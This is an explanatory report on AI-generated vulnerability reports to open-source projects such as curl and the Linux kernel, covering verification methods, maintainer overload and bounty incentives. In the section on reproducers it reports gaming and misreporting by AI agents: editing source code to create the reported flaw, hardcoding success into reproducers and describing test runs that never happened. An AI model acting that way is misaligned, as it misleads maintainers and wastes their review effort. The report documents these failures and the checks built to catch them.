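*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) examines how developers discuss the problem, and describes AI as making contributions easier to produce while leaving maintainers to check their quality. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) studies why reviewers reject bounty reports, using reports that HackerOne has made public, which may differ from those that stay private.

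*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) is much larger, covering 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. It separates reports that people wrote with AI's help from those in which an AI found the bug. Maintainers took more steps to validate the AI-assisted reports but followed up less on the AI-discovered ones. They may have dismissed the AI-discovered reports too readily, or those reports may have needed less discussion. Counts of follow-up actions are not enough to tell which.

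Knowing who wrote a report no longer helps curl much with triage. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg wrote in October 2026 that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months. Most of those reports were accurate, so a filter that rejected AI-written text would also have rejected the real vulnerabilities.

### How far the problem persists

Fabricated reports have almost disappeared at curl since the spring of 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported that the confirmation rate had returned to 15% to 16% by April, and his October slides show that the slop rate was still low in September. Several things changed at about the same time, including the quality of the AI tools and the bounty, which ended, so curl's figures alone cannot show which change caused the decline.

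Other programmes were still struggling. Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as Markovic reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google gave no figures, and an invalid report is not necessarily fabricated. In March, the company had complained about both hallucinated bugs and real bugs with little impact, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

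The quality of reports also seems to depend on how they are submitted. In *huntr.com discontinued*, the Apache Software Foundation said it would no longer accept reports from huntr.com, a commercial bounty platform, because their number had "exploded" and their quality "imploded". Most of the reports that reached Apache by its normal route also involved AI, but those from huntr.com seemed especially sloppy, so AI use alone does not explain the difference. huntr.com paid for vulnerabilities in some Apache projects, which may have attracted careless senders, though Apache also suspected that people had moved there because other bounties had closed.

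A report can also be false when all the code in it is real. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, defnull, an open-source maintainer, describes reports in which the circumstances of an attack are made up. In one, an attacker could run code on a server by forging a cookie, but only if the attacker already had the secret key that protects the cookies. Another concerned an internal function that fails on certain input. The reproducer called that function directly, bypassing its usual safeguards, and did not show how an attacker could pass it the same input through the software's public functions.

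## What agents can verify about their own findings

Running the reported attack once would have exposed many of the fabricated reports that curl received. An agent with the source code and a working copy of the program can do that, along with several other checks, before anyone sends a report. Researchers have measured very different error rates for these checks, partly because each one tests something different.

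### Rereading the source code

The check that takes the least work is for an agent to reread the code and look for a reason the finding is wrong. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested this on warnings from static analysers, which produce many false alarms. In one benchmark program, an attacker seemed able to change a database query through a browser cookie, and a language model without tools accepted the warning. An agent worked out that the program would use the cookie only if 232 were not greater than 200, so the cookie could never reach the query, and it correctly dismissed the warning.

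The best set-up lowered the false-positive rate on the benchmark from 92% to 6.3%. Agents identified up to 93.3% of the false alarms that CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, raised in real projects.

These results may not carry over to a language model's own findings. As Agarwal (2026) points out in *Refute-or-Promote*, a static analyser follows fixed rules, so it makes different mistakes from the model that reviews its warnings. When one model reviews another's findings, the two may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data.

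### A second model as critic

A critic can avoid some of the first agent's mistakes if it starts without that agent's reasoning or runs on a different model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, does both when it scans its own code. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a separate agent that tries to disprove each finding and cannot report any of its own. A second system, running on a different model, then judges the remaining findings.

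Agarwal also told critic models to refute each finding, and showed some of them only the claim, without the arguments for it. Over 31 days, Agarwal used this method on seven targets, including encryption libraries and compilers. The critics rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Critics from a different model family removed only about five findings that had survived the earlier rounds, but these would otherwise have moved on towards disclosure.

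The method's worst failure was a false finding in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents reported a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and observing how the program reacts. More than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, and ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed the flaw. Another agent, which started afresh, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker could not have told them apart and the flaw did not exist.

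All the reviewers had wrongly assumed that if the padding (filler added before encryption) was valid, OpenSSL must have recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered copy with valid padding produces a wrong key, and decryption fails the same way it does when the padding is invalid. Agarwal now requires a practical test for every security finding, however many agents agree.

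### What a second check adds

Suppose an agent has 1,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and 20 of them (2%) are real. A check passes 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 18 real findings and 49 false ones, so only 27% of those that pass are real, even though the check is right about nearly 95% of the candidates. The table shows the effect of adding a second check.

| Second check | Real findings left | False findings left | Share that are real |
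|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Same error rates, independent errors | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Passes 60% of the first check's false findings | 16.2 | 29.4 | 36% |
| Repeats every decision of the first check | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The large improvement in the second row depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. Agarwal cites a study by Kim and colleagues, who found that language models agree about 60% of the time when both are wrong, and that the errors of more capable models overlap more. The agreement rate doesn't directly measure the share of false findings that a second model would let through, but if that share were also 60%, the second check would raise the share of real findings only from 27% to 36%.

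Critics can also be too lenient. Agarwal cites another study, by Jain and colleagues, which did not concern vulnerabilities. In it, models acting as judges accepted 96% of correct outputs but recognised fewer than 25% of wrong ones. A security check with those error rates would pass 19 of the 20 real findings and at least 735 false ones. Only about 2.5% of the findings that passed would be real, hardly more than before the check.

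Every check also discards some real flaws, and two independent checks would lose about four of the 20 in the example. Agarwal's critics unanimously rejected a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they thought triggering it would take an input of at least 174 megabytes, too large for a plausible attack. Another agent then searched for a smaller input and found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw now has a CVE record.

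The quality of the original search also matters. If 20% of the candidates were real instead of 2%, a single check with the same error rates would produce a list that was 82% real. A published precision rate therefore describes the search and the check together, and the same check may do much worse on another system's candidates.

### A crash under a memory checker

A crash under a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer is good evidence that a memory error has occurred, but it does not show which code caused the error. To test a library, an agent has to write a small program that calls the library's functions. If that program breaks the library's rules, the library may crash even if its own code has no bug.

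*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a crash in libaom, a video library that the Chromium browser uses. The test program labelled an image as one format but allocated memory for a more compact one. The crash occurred several layers deep in libaom's own code, so it looked like a bug in the library. PromeFuzz, an older tool, had a language model assess the crash from a list of the functions involved and a summary of the documentation, and the model incorrectly attributed it to the library.

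Lyu and colleagues ran PromeFuzz and two other tools on 20 libraries and checked by hand every distinct crash that the tools attributed to a library bug. Between 94% and 99.7% of those attributions were wrong, depending on the tool. Only one of PromeFuzz's 316 attributions was correct.

In the team's system, FuzzAgent, an agent inspects the program's memory at the time of the crash and then looks up the rule that applies. FuzzAgent reduced 1,098 crashes to 128 suspected library bugs, of which 102 were real, a false-positive rate of 20%. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of them.

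The researchers' own tests eliminated 20 of the 26 false positives. In 12 of these, the agent had not found the relevant rule in the library's documentation, and in the other eight it had misjudged the cause. A stronger model classified 14 of the same 20 cases correctly. The researchers did not report how it classified the real bugs, so some of the improvement may have come from a greater tendency to reject reports, whether or not the bugs were real.

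Even with the documentation, it can be hard to decide whether a library or the code calling it is at fault for a crash. *MASFuzzer* (2026) reports that a similar system found 43 distinct crashes, 27 of which came from incorrect use of the library. In 17 of those 27, the calling code broke a documented rule, but the documentation would not have settled the question for the other ten. C libraries often do not check their inputs, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the caller or the library should have prevented the crash.

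### A working reproducer

An agent usually writes its own reproducer, which may demonstrate something other than the claimed flaw. In Agarwal's work on the encryption library wolfSSL, a reproducer seemed to detect a leak of secret information but had measured its own calculation instead of the library's.

*PoC-Gym* (2026) examines reproducers that passed an automated test without reaching the vulnerable code. Some had the successful result written into them, and others simulated the flaw. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that agents replaced built-in functions with stand-ins in tests of packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. The researchers therefore checked every apparently successful reproducer by hand.

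Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make their attack work, then reported the flaw they had created. Others proved only that a function for running commands does run commands. Cloudflare now runs each reproducer as a test on an untouched copy of the code. It also uses an ordinary program, with no AI model, to check that the files and functions in a report exist, a check that evilginx's report would have failed.

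An agent may also describe a test run that never took place. The system in *AnyPoC* (2026) therefore has a second agent copy the reproducer into a fresh environment and run it there. In one example, the second agent tried several settings, never saw the expected error and rejected the reproducer. The second agent also has to judge whether a real user or attacker could bring about the same situation through normal use, which is harder because the answer depends on more than a test's output.

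Cloudflare treats a finding as fake if the agent cannot produce a working reproducer. This rule saves reviewers' time but must also discard some real flaws. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates that roughly half of a sample of published vulnerability advisories came without proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Some of the people who wrote them may have withheld a proof, and others may have lacked the equipment to produce one. Cloudflare's agents can request tools they lack, such as a virtual machine with a particular operating system, and had done so 25,472 times by June 2026.

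### A demonstrated effect, and a patch that removes it

A reproducer may show only that a function misbehaves when called directly. Stronger evidence comes from attacking a complete test system as an outsider would and checking the result, for example whether the attacker obtained a secret file. *Ulysses* describes a harness that does this for websites and separately checks the effect on the running system, instead of accepting the agent's account of the attack as proof.

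The lowest error rates come from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. *SmartPoC* (2025) describes a system in which a language model adds measuring points to the code, but the verdict depends on what the program then does. Experts upheld 98.3% of the system's confirmations on one set of contracts and 98.7% on another. Smart contracts are probably an easy case, because a theft shows up as a change in a balance. The figures also cover only the flaws that the system confirmed, not the real ones it missed.

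FuzzAgent found 21 bugs in libaom. A crafted file or an unusual option could trigger seven of them through the library's own command-line tools, so the agent's test program can't be their cause. The other 14 may be just as real, but their effect on users depends on how other applications call the library.

Even a complete attack may be unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. The HTTP/2 flaw that Luna Tong found with OSS Scanner could let a malicious server run code on a curl user's machine, but only if the user uploaded about 135 kilobytes to that server. The attacker would also have to know the type of processor and predict the application's memory layout, which varies between systems. The curl team expected most attempts to end in a crash, so it rated the flaw high rather than critical. A successful demonstration on one prepared system would not have been enough to decide that rating.

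Cloudflare also requires a patch with every confirmed finding. The test must fail before the patch and pass afterwards, which ties the effect to particular lines of code. The wolfSSL reproducer that measured its own calculation would have failed this check, because no change to the library could have altered the result. But the test will also pass if an agent mistakes intended behaviour for a flaw and removes it. Passing also doesn't show that the patch is fit for release.

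### How curl's maintainers judged a scan

The Mythos scan of curl in May 2026 checked its findings by rereading the code. According to its report, quoted in Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), several agents read files in parallel, and the main session then re-verified each candidate "by direct source inspection". The report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed" on that basis, but the curl team accepted only one. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

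Running the code would probably not have prevented those three errors. A reproducer will demonstrate a shortcoming, and a patch can remove it, even if the documentation describes it accurately. The agents seem to have understood what the code did but not what the curl project had promised its users.

Five findings are weak evidence of how accurate such scans are in general. One more or one fewer acceptance would have changed the rate by 20 percentage points.

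### What the 94.2% figure counts

Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2% for its models' findings, which seems hard to reconcile with curl accepting one vulnerability out of five. The figure comes from outside security firms, which reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 valid. Anthropic says the firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is a real bug and rate its severity.

The valid findings include duplicates of flaws already reported and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair. Such a bug may fall outside the range of attacks the project tries to prevent, for example, or lie in code that programs rarely reach. Anthropic counts these findings as valid because the firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report. It acknowledges that the firms can wrongly accept or reject a finding, and it considers the number of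 patches a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. The firms mainly decide whether the problem is real, while curl's team also decides whether it is a vulnerability in curl. The firms would probably count the ordinary bug in the Mythos report as valid, and they might count the three documented shortcomings as "won't fix" findings. A project could receive only findings that the firms consider valid and still decide that most of them are not vulnerabilities.

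The two rates also come from very different samples. The firms' findings come from many projects, few of which have had as much scrutiny as curl. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the 6,376 are not a random sample of its models' candidates. The true-positive rate among the unreviewed candidates could be much lower.

The firms agreed with Claude less often about severity than about whether a flaw was real. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that by May 2026, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so Claude had overestimated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws. Agarwal saw the same tendency on a small scale, with critics lowering eight of the nine severity scores they reviewed.

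### Questions that a test cannot settle

A good test can settle whether a behaviour occurs when the program runs. To decide whether that behaviour is a vulnerability, somebody also has to know whether it is documented, whether anyone uses the software in a way that triggers it, whether the finding is new and how much harm it could do.

The documentation is the easiest of these for an agent to check because it is text. The Mythos scan of curl concentrated on the program code directories, so the agents may not have read the documentation. If they didn't, a wider search might have removed three of the five findings. But maintainers also follow unwritten rules. FuzzAgent reported that a file could make libvpx, another video library, run out of memory. The maintainers closed the report because the format allows images of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, so they expect the library to need enormous amounts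 of memory.

Agents have even less information about how people use the software. In a companion post to *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg complains that AI models produce "crazy sequences or option combinations" for curl that no real application is likely to use. In other cases the misbehaviour happens every time, so a developer would notice it before releasing the application. An agent can keep trying an almost unlimited number of combinations, and each may yield a perfect reproducer for a problem no user will ever have.

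An agent can search published CVE records and recent code changes to find out whether a flaw is new, but it cannot see what other people have reported privately. Cloudflare avoids this problem by keeping all findings about its own code in one place. Of the 13,841 findings there in June, it identified 5,442 (39%) as duplicates. All findings from its main harness had already passed a critic, so checking that a finding is accurate does little to establish that it is new.

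Cloudflare can also estimate how much a flaw matters. Its agents read the company's internal wiki, support tickets and configuration files to find out whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in the systems Cloudflare runs. This left 7,245 findings for its engineers, though Cloudflare does not report how many the engineers agreed with. An agent scanning curl has no comparable records. Even curl's maintainers do not know how most applications use their library, so they rate severity based on curl alone and leave users to judge their own risk.

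People who agree on the technical facts can still disagree about the risk. The reporter of the certificate flaw that curl had rated "lower than LOW" agreed with curl on how the function had behaved, but appealed to MITRE in February 2026. MITRE asked for curl's reasons again in May and June, then decided on 24 June that the flaw should not have a CVE record. Another test run would not have settled the dispute, which was about how likely the necessary conditions were.

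### Would a written threat model help?

If agents lack this knowledge, projects could write it down in a threat model. This document describes which attackers a project defends against, which parts of the system it trusts and which problems it considers out of scope. An agent could then use it to drop some of the findings that maintainers would reject.

Before the Apache Software Foundation's August 2026 scans, the committees of 75 projects, responsible for more than 180 code repositories, wrote threat models, and the foundation's security team checked each one against the code. The foundation reported that scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the agents spent less effort rediscovering deliberate design decisions. The threat models also kept many out-of-scope findings away from maintainers.

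The foundation plans extra rounds of adversarial review to remove findings that the threat models should have excluded, so some still came through. It has not published how many of the findings the projects accepted. The savings are therefore better established than any improvement in the agents' judgement.

curl's experience suggests that a list of rules will not be enough. The project already publishes such a list, but its team often decides severity by comparing a new report with recent ones, and its standards change. Stenberg has said that he intends to reject more reports of flaws that would not hurt any user, because the team cannot cope with the number it receives. A written threat model would have to change along with those standards.

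Lyu and colleagues suggest recording maintainers' decisions for each library and giving them to the agent. This could teach it unwritten rules such as the one about large images in libvpx. Curl's public archive of reports would be a good place to start. The record would help least with new kinds of cases, which have no earlier decision to follow. Somebody also has to keep it correct, because an agent that follows a mistaken rule will silently discard real vulnerabilities. For now, Lyu and colleagues have a person check every bug before they report it.

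## Accurate reports in greater numbers than maintainers can judge

In early 2026, security reports to curl and the Linux kernel became mostly accurate, and their number kept rising. Stenberg thinks the change at curl began around March. Unlike a fabricated report, an accurate one usually leaves maintainers with something to fix after they have reviewed it.

### Growth at curl and the Linux kernel

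When Stenberg published *From suspicion to published curl CVE* in September 2025, curl was receiving three or four reports a week. Seven arrived in the week covered by his *Daniel's week* mail of 11 April 2026, and the team confirmed one. By late May the average had passed one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026).

Confirmed vulnerabilities also accumulated faster than Stenberg expected. In his mail of 5 June 2026, he forecast about 60 CVE records for the year. In his mail of 12 June, he raised the forecast to more than 70 and calculated that curl would publish more in six months than in the previous three years combined. By November the team had confirmed 81, he reported in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026).

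AISLE (2026), whose AI analyser had scanned curl for months, thinks Stenberg caused part of the increase in reports. It says his 11 May post about the single vulnerability that Mythos had found "unleashed a wave of research". The post may well have attracted more people to curl, but it cannot explain the whole increase, because reports were already arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate in April.

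Reports to the Linux kernel's security list increased even more. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle them and leads development of the network software HAProxy, described the change in a comment that circulated in early April 2026. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. Over the following year or so, the number rose to perhaps ten a week, an increase Tarreau attributed entirely to AI slop. Since January 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, at least eleven times the original rate. Most of these reports were correct, although some now duplicated one another, and the list had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them.

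Tarreau's figures are rough and don't quite match Kroah-Hartman's count of about one hallucinated report a week, though the two men may have been describing different periods. Both accounts still show a very large increase in reports in 2026 that slop does not explain.

Stenberg also ran a poll on Mastodon, a social network, asking other maintainers about the trend. Maintainers of more than twenty open-source projects confirmed that they were receiving more reports of decent quality. Stenberg called the poll "totally unscientific", and overloaded maintainers were probably the most likely to answer it. It shows that other projects besides curl and the kernel are affected, but not how common the problem is.

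### More problems that need fixing

curl's confirmation rate was about 15% both before the slop years and again in April 2026. The rest of the reports had changed, however. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg wrote that about 43% of the year's earlier reports had described what the team calls "just a bug". The table compares this with the 415 reports that curl had received through its bounty by January 2024.

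| Outcome | Reports up to January 2024 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15% | about 15% |
| Ordinary bug | 19% | about 43% |
| Neither | 66% | about 42% |

The last figure for 2026 is approximate because it is what remains after subtracting the other two, which Stenberg gave at different times of the year. Even so, the share of reports that described something to fix rose from about a third to more than half. At seven reports a week, roughly one describes a vulnerability and three describe ordinary bugs. Under the older pattern, curl received fewer than two reports a week, and fewer than one a week described a vulnerability or a bug.

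Expert searches produced a similar mixture. In early June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week-long study of curl's code, part of a project with OpenAI that presumably used OpenAI's models, and sent the curl team 22 issues. The team treated one as a vulnerability and classified the rest as ordinary bugs, unclear documentation or, in a few cases, false positives.

The confirmation rate also depends on how strict the team is. In the autumn, curl began raising its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, and in November it accepted only five of the 45 that Anthropic's OSS Scanner had reported in a single batch. Stricter judging probably explains some of that low rate, so it is not directly comparable with the rates from spring.

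### Why accurate reports take longer

As reports become more accurate, the average report takes more work, even if reviewers can read it just as quickly as before. Maintainers only have to refute a false report, but when a report describes a real bug, they also have to patch it. If the bug is a vulnerability, someone also has to find out when the mistake entered the code and write an advisory.

Maintainers can't judge all the reports, because by October every report ran to hundreds of lines. A good reproducer helps them confirm that something goes wrong, but they still have to decide whether it is a vulnerability.

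That decision can be harder for flaws that do not corrupt memory. A memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities. The other 67 included mistakes such as using the wrong password. A memory checker does not flag a mistake like that, because the processor still executes the program normally, so a reviewer has to know what curl should have done instead.

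Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that each reader spends 30 minutes to three hours on a report. At that rate, three people who each read seven reports a week would together spend between 10.5 and 63 hours a week on them. The upper figure is more than one and a half full-time jobs, and neither figure includes writing patches or advisories. Most reports were poor when Stenberg made this estimate, so it may be too low for the long, accurate ones that came later.

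Reporters could take over some of this work, but Stenberg wrote in April that very few of them ever contributed a fix or helped with one. AI has made it much easier to find and demonstrate a flaw, but it has helped less with the later steps, which require someone to know the project and take responsibility for the change.

Security reports take priority, so other work has to wait. In early June, curl reached its feature freeze, the point before each release when the team stops adding new features. Stenberg apologised on the project's mailing list for not merging more of the pending changes, because security reports had kept him from reviewing them. The contributors who wrote those changes and the users who wanted them had to wait for a later release.

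Better models will not necessarily relieve this pressure. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an argument by six authors writing for the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They accept that AI-written contributions may improve, but point out that a human will still have to assess the additional volume. Their argument is about code contributions in general, but it applies at least as strongly to security reports.

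### Unlikely conditions and inflated severity

Many of the accurate reports concern combinations of options that hardly anyone would use. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complained that "we save no users" by issuing CVE records for such problems.

A flaw that the curl project fixed in June shows how differently people can rate the same unusual conditions. Users can store their names and passwords for various servers in a file called .netrc. The flaw could occur when a user told curl to look there for a password and also put a user name in the web address. If the file had no entry for that name but had one for someone else on the same server, curl could use the other person's password. The curl project rated the flaw low, according to its entry in OSV, a public vulnerability database (*CURL-CVE-2026-8926*, 2026).

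Other organisations scored the flaw on the ten-point CVSS scale. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8926* lists the company's own score of 4.8 (medium) and a score of 9.1 (critical) from cve.org, the website of the CVE catalogue. Both scores are based on the assumption that the flaw could expose highly confidential information. But Red Hat judged an attack difficult and assumed that the attacker would need some existing access and the user's involvement, while the higher score is based on an easy attack that needs neither. A company that prioritises patches by the higher score would treat this flaw as an emergency.

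Reports also tend to overstate the severity of flaws. Stenberg considers it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to rate a flaw in curl too low. He adds that both humans and AI models misjudge severity. Because nearly all the errors are overestimates, the team can't accept a reporter's rating without checking it.

The most serious reports are fairly easy to pick out. Over the past few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity. Most reports now require the team to decide whether a small flaw is a vulnerability at all, which takes longer.

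The curl team has discussed dismissing every low-severity report. But if it refused to issue a CVE record for a real vulnerability, the reporter could appeal and another organisation could issue one, so the team still has to judge each report.

### The real defects

The reports have also led to many useful repairs. Over about a year, AISLE's engineers found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or individual has. They include the oldest security flaw reported in the project. Stenberg says curl has had only good experiences with the company. Its skilled staff vouch for the findings and have written several dozen changes to curl's code. A sender can evidently report many flaws without leaving the maintainers to deal with them alone, although few senders have a company's resources.

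On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic sent the most important report of the year. The flaw, now known as CVE-2026-92392, affected uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol. Curl uses HTTP/2 by default for secure addresses if the server supports it, so the faulty code was part of an everyday function.

curl had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021, as Stenberg noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), and the more recent was the SOCKS5 flaw of 2023. An attack could succeed only under strict conditions, as The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) also emphasised. Stenberg called Tong's report and its reproducer "awesome".

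The team shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six and published the fix on 14 October, together with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities. That was 29 days after the report, compared with 11 days for the SOCKS5 flaw. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg explained that the team hadn't wanted to create new problems by rushing. The extra time also let the team finish more of the other fixes.

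In May, Stenberg had considered it good news that almost nobody was finding terrible vulnerabilities in curl, and that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. He did not rule out another, and Tong reported one less than four months later. So a long run of minor findings was no reason to stop reading new reports. But one severe flaw does not make the hundreds of minor reports equally worthwhile, and nobody has measured how many attacks the other fixes will prevent.

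### The Linux Foundation survey

On 20 October 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, published a survey covering a wider range of projects. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, which Red Hat sponsored, is about pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), not vulnerability reports. But both need attention from the same maintainers, so time spent on one leaves less for the other.

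The sample was 234 contributors and maintainers, according to Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). The questions covered the number and quality of contributions, review time, maintainers' concerns and projects' rules about AI. The form, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, was available in English, Chinese and Japanese and took 15 to 20 minutes. It was meant for open-source contributors and maintainers, whether or not they used AI, and offered participants a discount on the foundation's training courses.

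Fifty-nine percent of the maintainers said that contributions had grown since generative AI became common, and the maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality "AI slop". The figures were higher in projects with more than 50 contributors, at 69% and 31%, according to the Linux Foundation's announcement, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. Maintainers of these large projects also complained most about slow reviews, even though they can share the work among more reviewers.

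In these large projects, burnout had replaced code quality as maintainers' main concern. Carter adds in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of their maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer. Many submissions looked clean at first but lacked proper tests or did not fit the project's design. Similarly, curl's reviewers can no longer infer much about whether a security problem matters from how polished the report is.

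AI can help reviewers too. Three in four maintainers used it to vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors, and people who used AI said it cut their review time by more than 40%. This could be consistent with the complaints about longer reviews, since a tool may save a reviewer time on each reading while the contributions need more rounds of questions and corrections.

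Rudra reported in *Red Hat Funded a Report* (2026) that only 35% of projects had a formal policy permitting AI contributions and that one in ten banned them. About a quarter of maintainers had no particular way of checking AI-assisted code.

These percentages are uncertain. Even a random sample of 234 people would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and this sample was not random. The people most annoyed by AI, or most interested in it, may have been the most willing to answer. The figures for large projects are even less certain because they come from only some of the respondents. The 25% is an average of people's impressions, not a count of pull requests.

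*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) counted only the pull requests that maintainers had openly labelled as slop. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in 14% of cases. The later decline could mean that contributions improved, or that maintainers stopped labelling the bad ones.

Maintainers typically closed these pull requests within three days, usually without giving a reason. When they did give one, it was sometimes only that the code looked like AI. They can do this because rejecting a proposed change leaves the software as it was, whereas rejecting an accurate vulnerability report leaves users exposed to attack. A security team therefore needs a better reason to close a report, and finding one takes time.

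The shortage of reviewing time may extend beyond open-source maintainers. In the Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a separate study of security practitioners, three in five teams said they shipped code faster than security reviews could cover it. False positives from scanning tools had increased workloads by 30%.

### Effects on maintainers' work and health

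Stenberg normally works about 50 hours a week on curl, including late evenings and weekends, and does not recommend this to anyone else. In May 2026 he wrote that he was working more than ever and spending almost all his days on security reports. His wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He was also worried about his teammates and thought he might soon have to work less.

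He described the pressure as mainly mental. If the team did not close reports about as fast as they arrived, the list of possible flaws would grow, and knowing the list existed was itself a strain. He also fell several weeks behind with his weekly mails, partly because of travel, and decided to give no more talks until September. He had accepted too many talks that spring, so the reports were not the only cause of his exhaustion.

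The team could legally ignore the reports, because curl comes with no guarantee, but Stenberg gives several reasons why it does not. The maintainers feel responsible for software they have helped put on billions of devices, and the project's reputation depends on fixing its flaws. Some of them also sell support for curl under contracts that require them to provide secure releases. Those contracts pay for some of the maintainers' time, so ignoring reports could eventually leave the project with even fewer people to review them.

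The strain continued into the autumn, even though curl had closed to security reports in July. On 20 October, Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and "brought to the brink of what we can muster". He expected no decrease for at least several months. His posts are the main evidence for how the team feels, and they don't include the other members' hours or health records. But they are consistent with the burnout that the Linux Foundation found in other large projects, and with Tarreau's statement that the kernel's security list needed more people.

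## Bounties, entry rules and pauses

Maintainers can do little to speed up the review of a long, accurate report, so many have tried to receive fewer reports. During 2026, bounty programmes cut or ended payments, platforms limited how much unproven accounts could submit, and curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month. Most of these measures affect whether senders, consciously or not, judge a report worth submitting.

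### What a report is worth to its sender

Suppose first that senders care only about money. A report is then worth sending if

*pR* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Here *p* is the chance that the project accepts the report, *R* is the reward, *c* is the cost of producing the report and *F* is any penalty for a rejected one.

If a bounty pays $500 and rejected reports carry no penalty, a researcher who spends ten hours on a report, at $20 an hour, has costs of $200 and needs a 40% chance of success to break even. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a form may spend a dollar's worth of time and computing, and breaks even if one report in 500 succeeds. At a 5% chance, which was about curl's confirmation rate in 2025, each such report earns $25 on average. A hundred of them would cost the sender $100 and bring in $2,500. Three reviewers who each spent half an hour per report would need 150 hours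 in total to read them.

The bounty and costs in this example are invented, but a 5% chance of payment is not unusually high. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security company has paid for 1,343 (19%) of the 7,091 submissions to its public programme since December 2017. That average includes careful researchers, so a careless sender should expect a lower rate.

The table shows the average profit per report under several rules. The careful researcher is assumed to have a 60% chance of success.

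| Rule | Cheap report (5% chance, costs $1) | Careful report (60% chance, costs $200) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 bounty | $24 | $100 |
| Bounty cut to $250 | $11.50 | −$50 |
| No bounty | −$1 | −$200 |
| $500 bounty, $30 deposit lost on rejection | −$4.50 | $88 |
| $500 bounty, reproducer required | −$6 | $100 |

The last row assumes that a reproducer adds $30 to the cost of the cheap report and nothing to the cost of the careful one, which already included a reproducer. Halving the bounty drives away the careful researcher first, because their costs are higher. A deposit or a required reproducer mostly affects the cheap report.

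But senders act on what they believe their chance of success is, and many overestimate it. *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, from the commercial bounty platform Bugcrowd, uses "sloptimism" for reports whose senders trust the language model more than the evidence. A sender who wrongly believes a report has a 50% chance of success would gladly risk the $30 deposit.

### Cutting or ending payment

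curl started its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The project's notice, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, blames "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". curl also stopped helping researchers to claim rewards for its flaws from anyone else. Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for using AI, thought ending the payments was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

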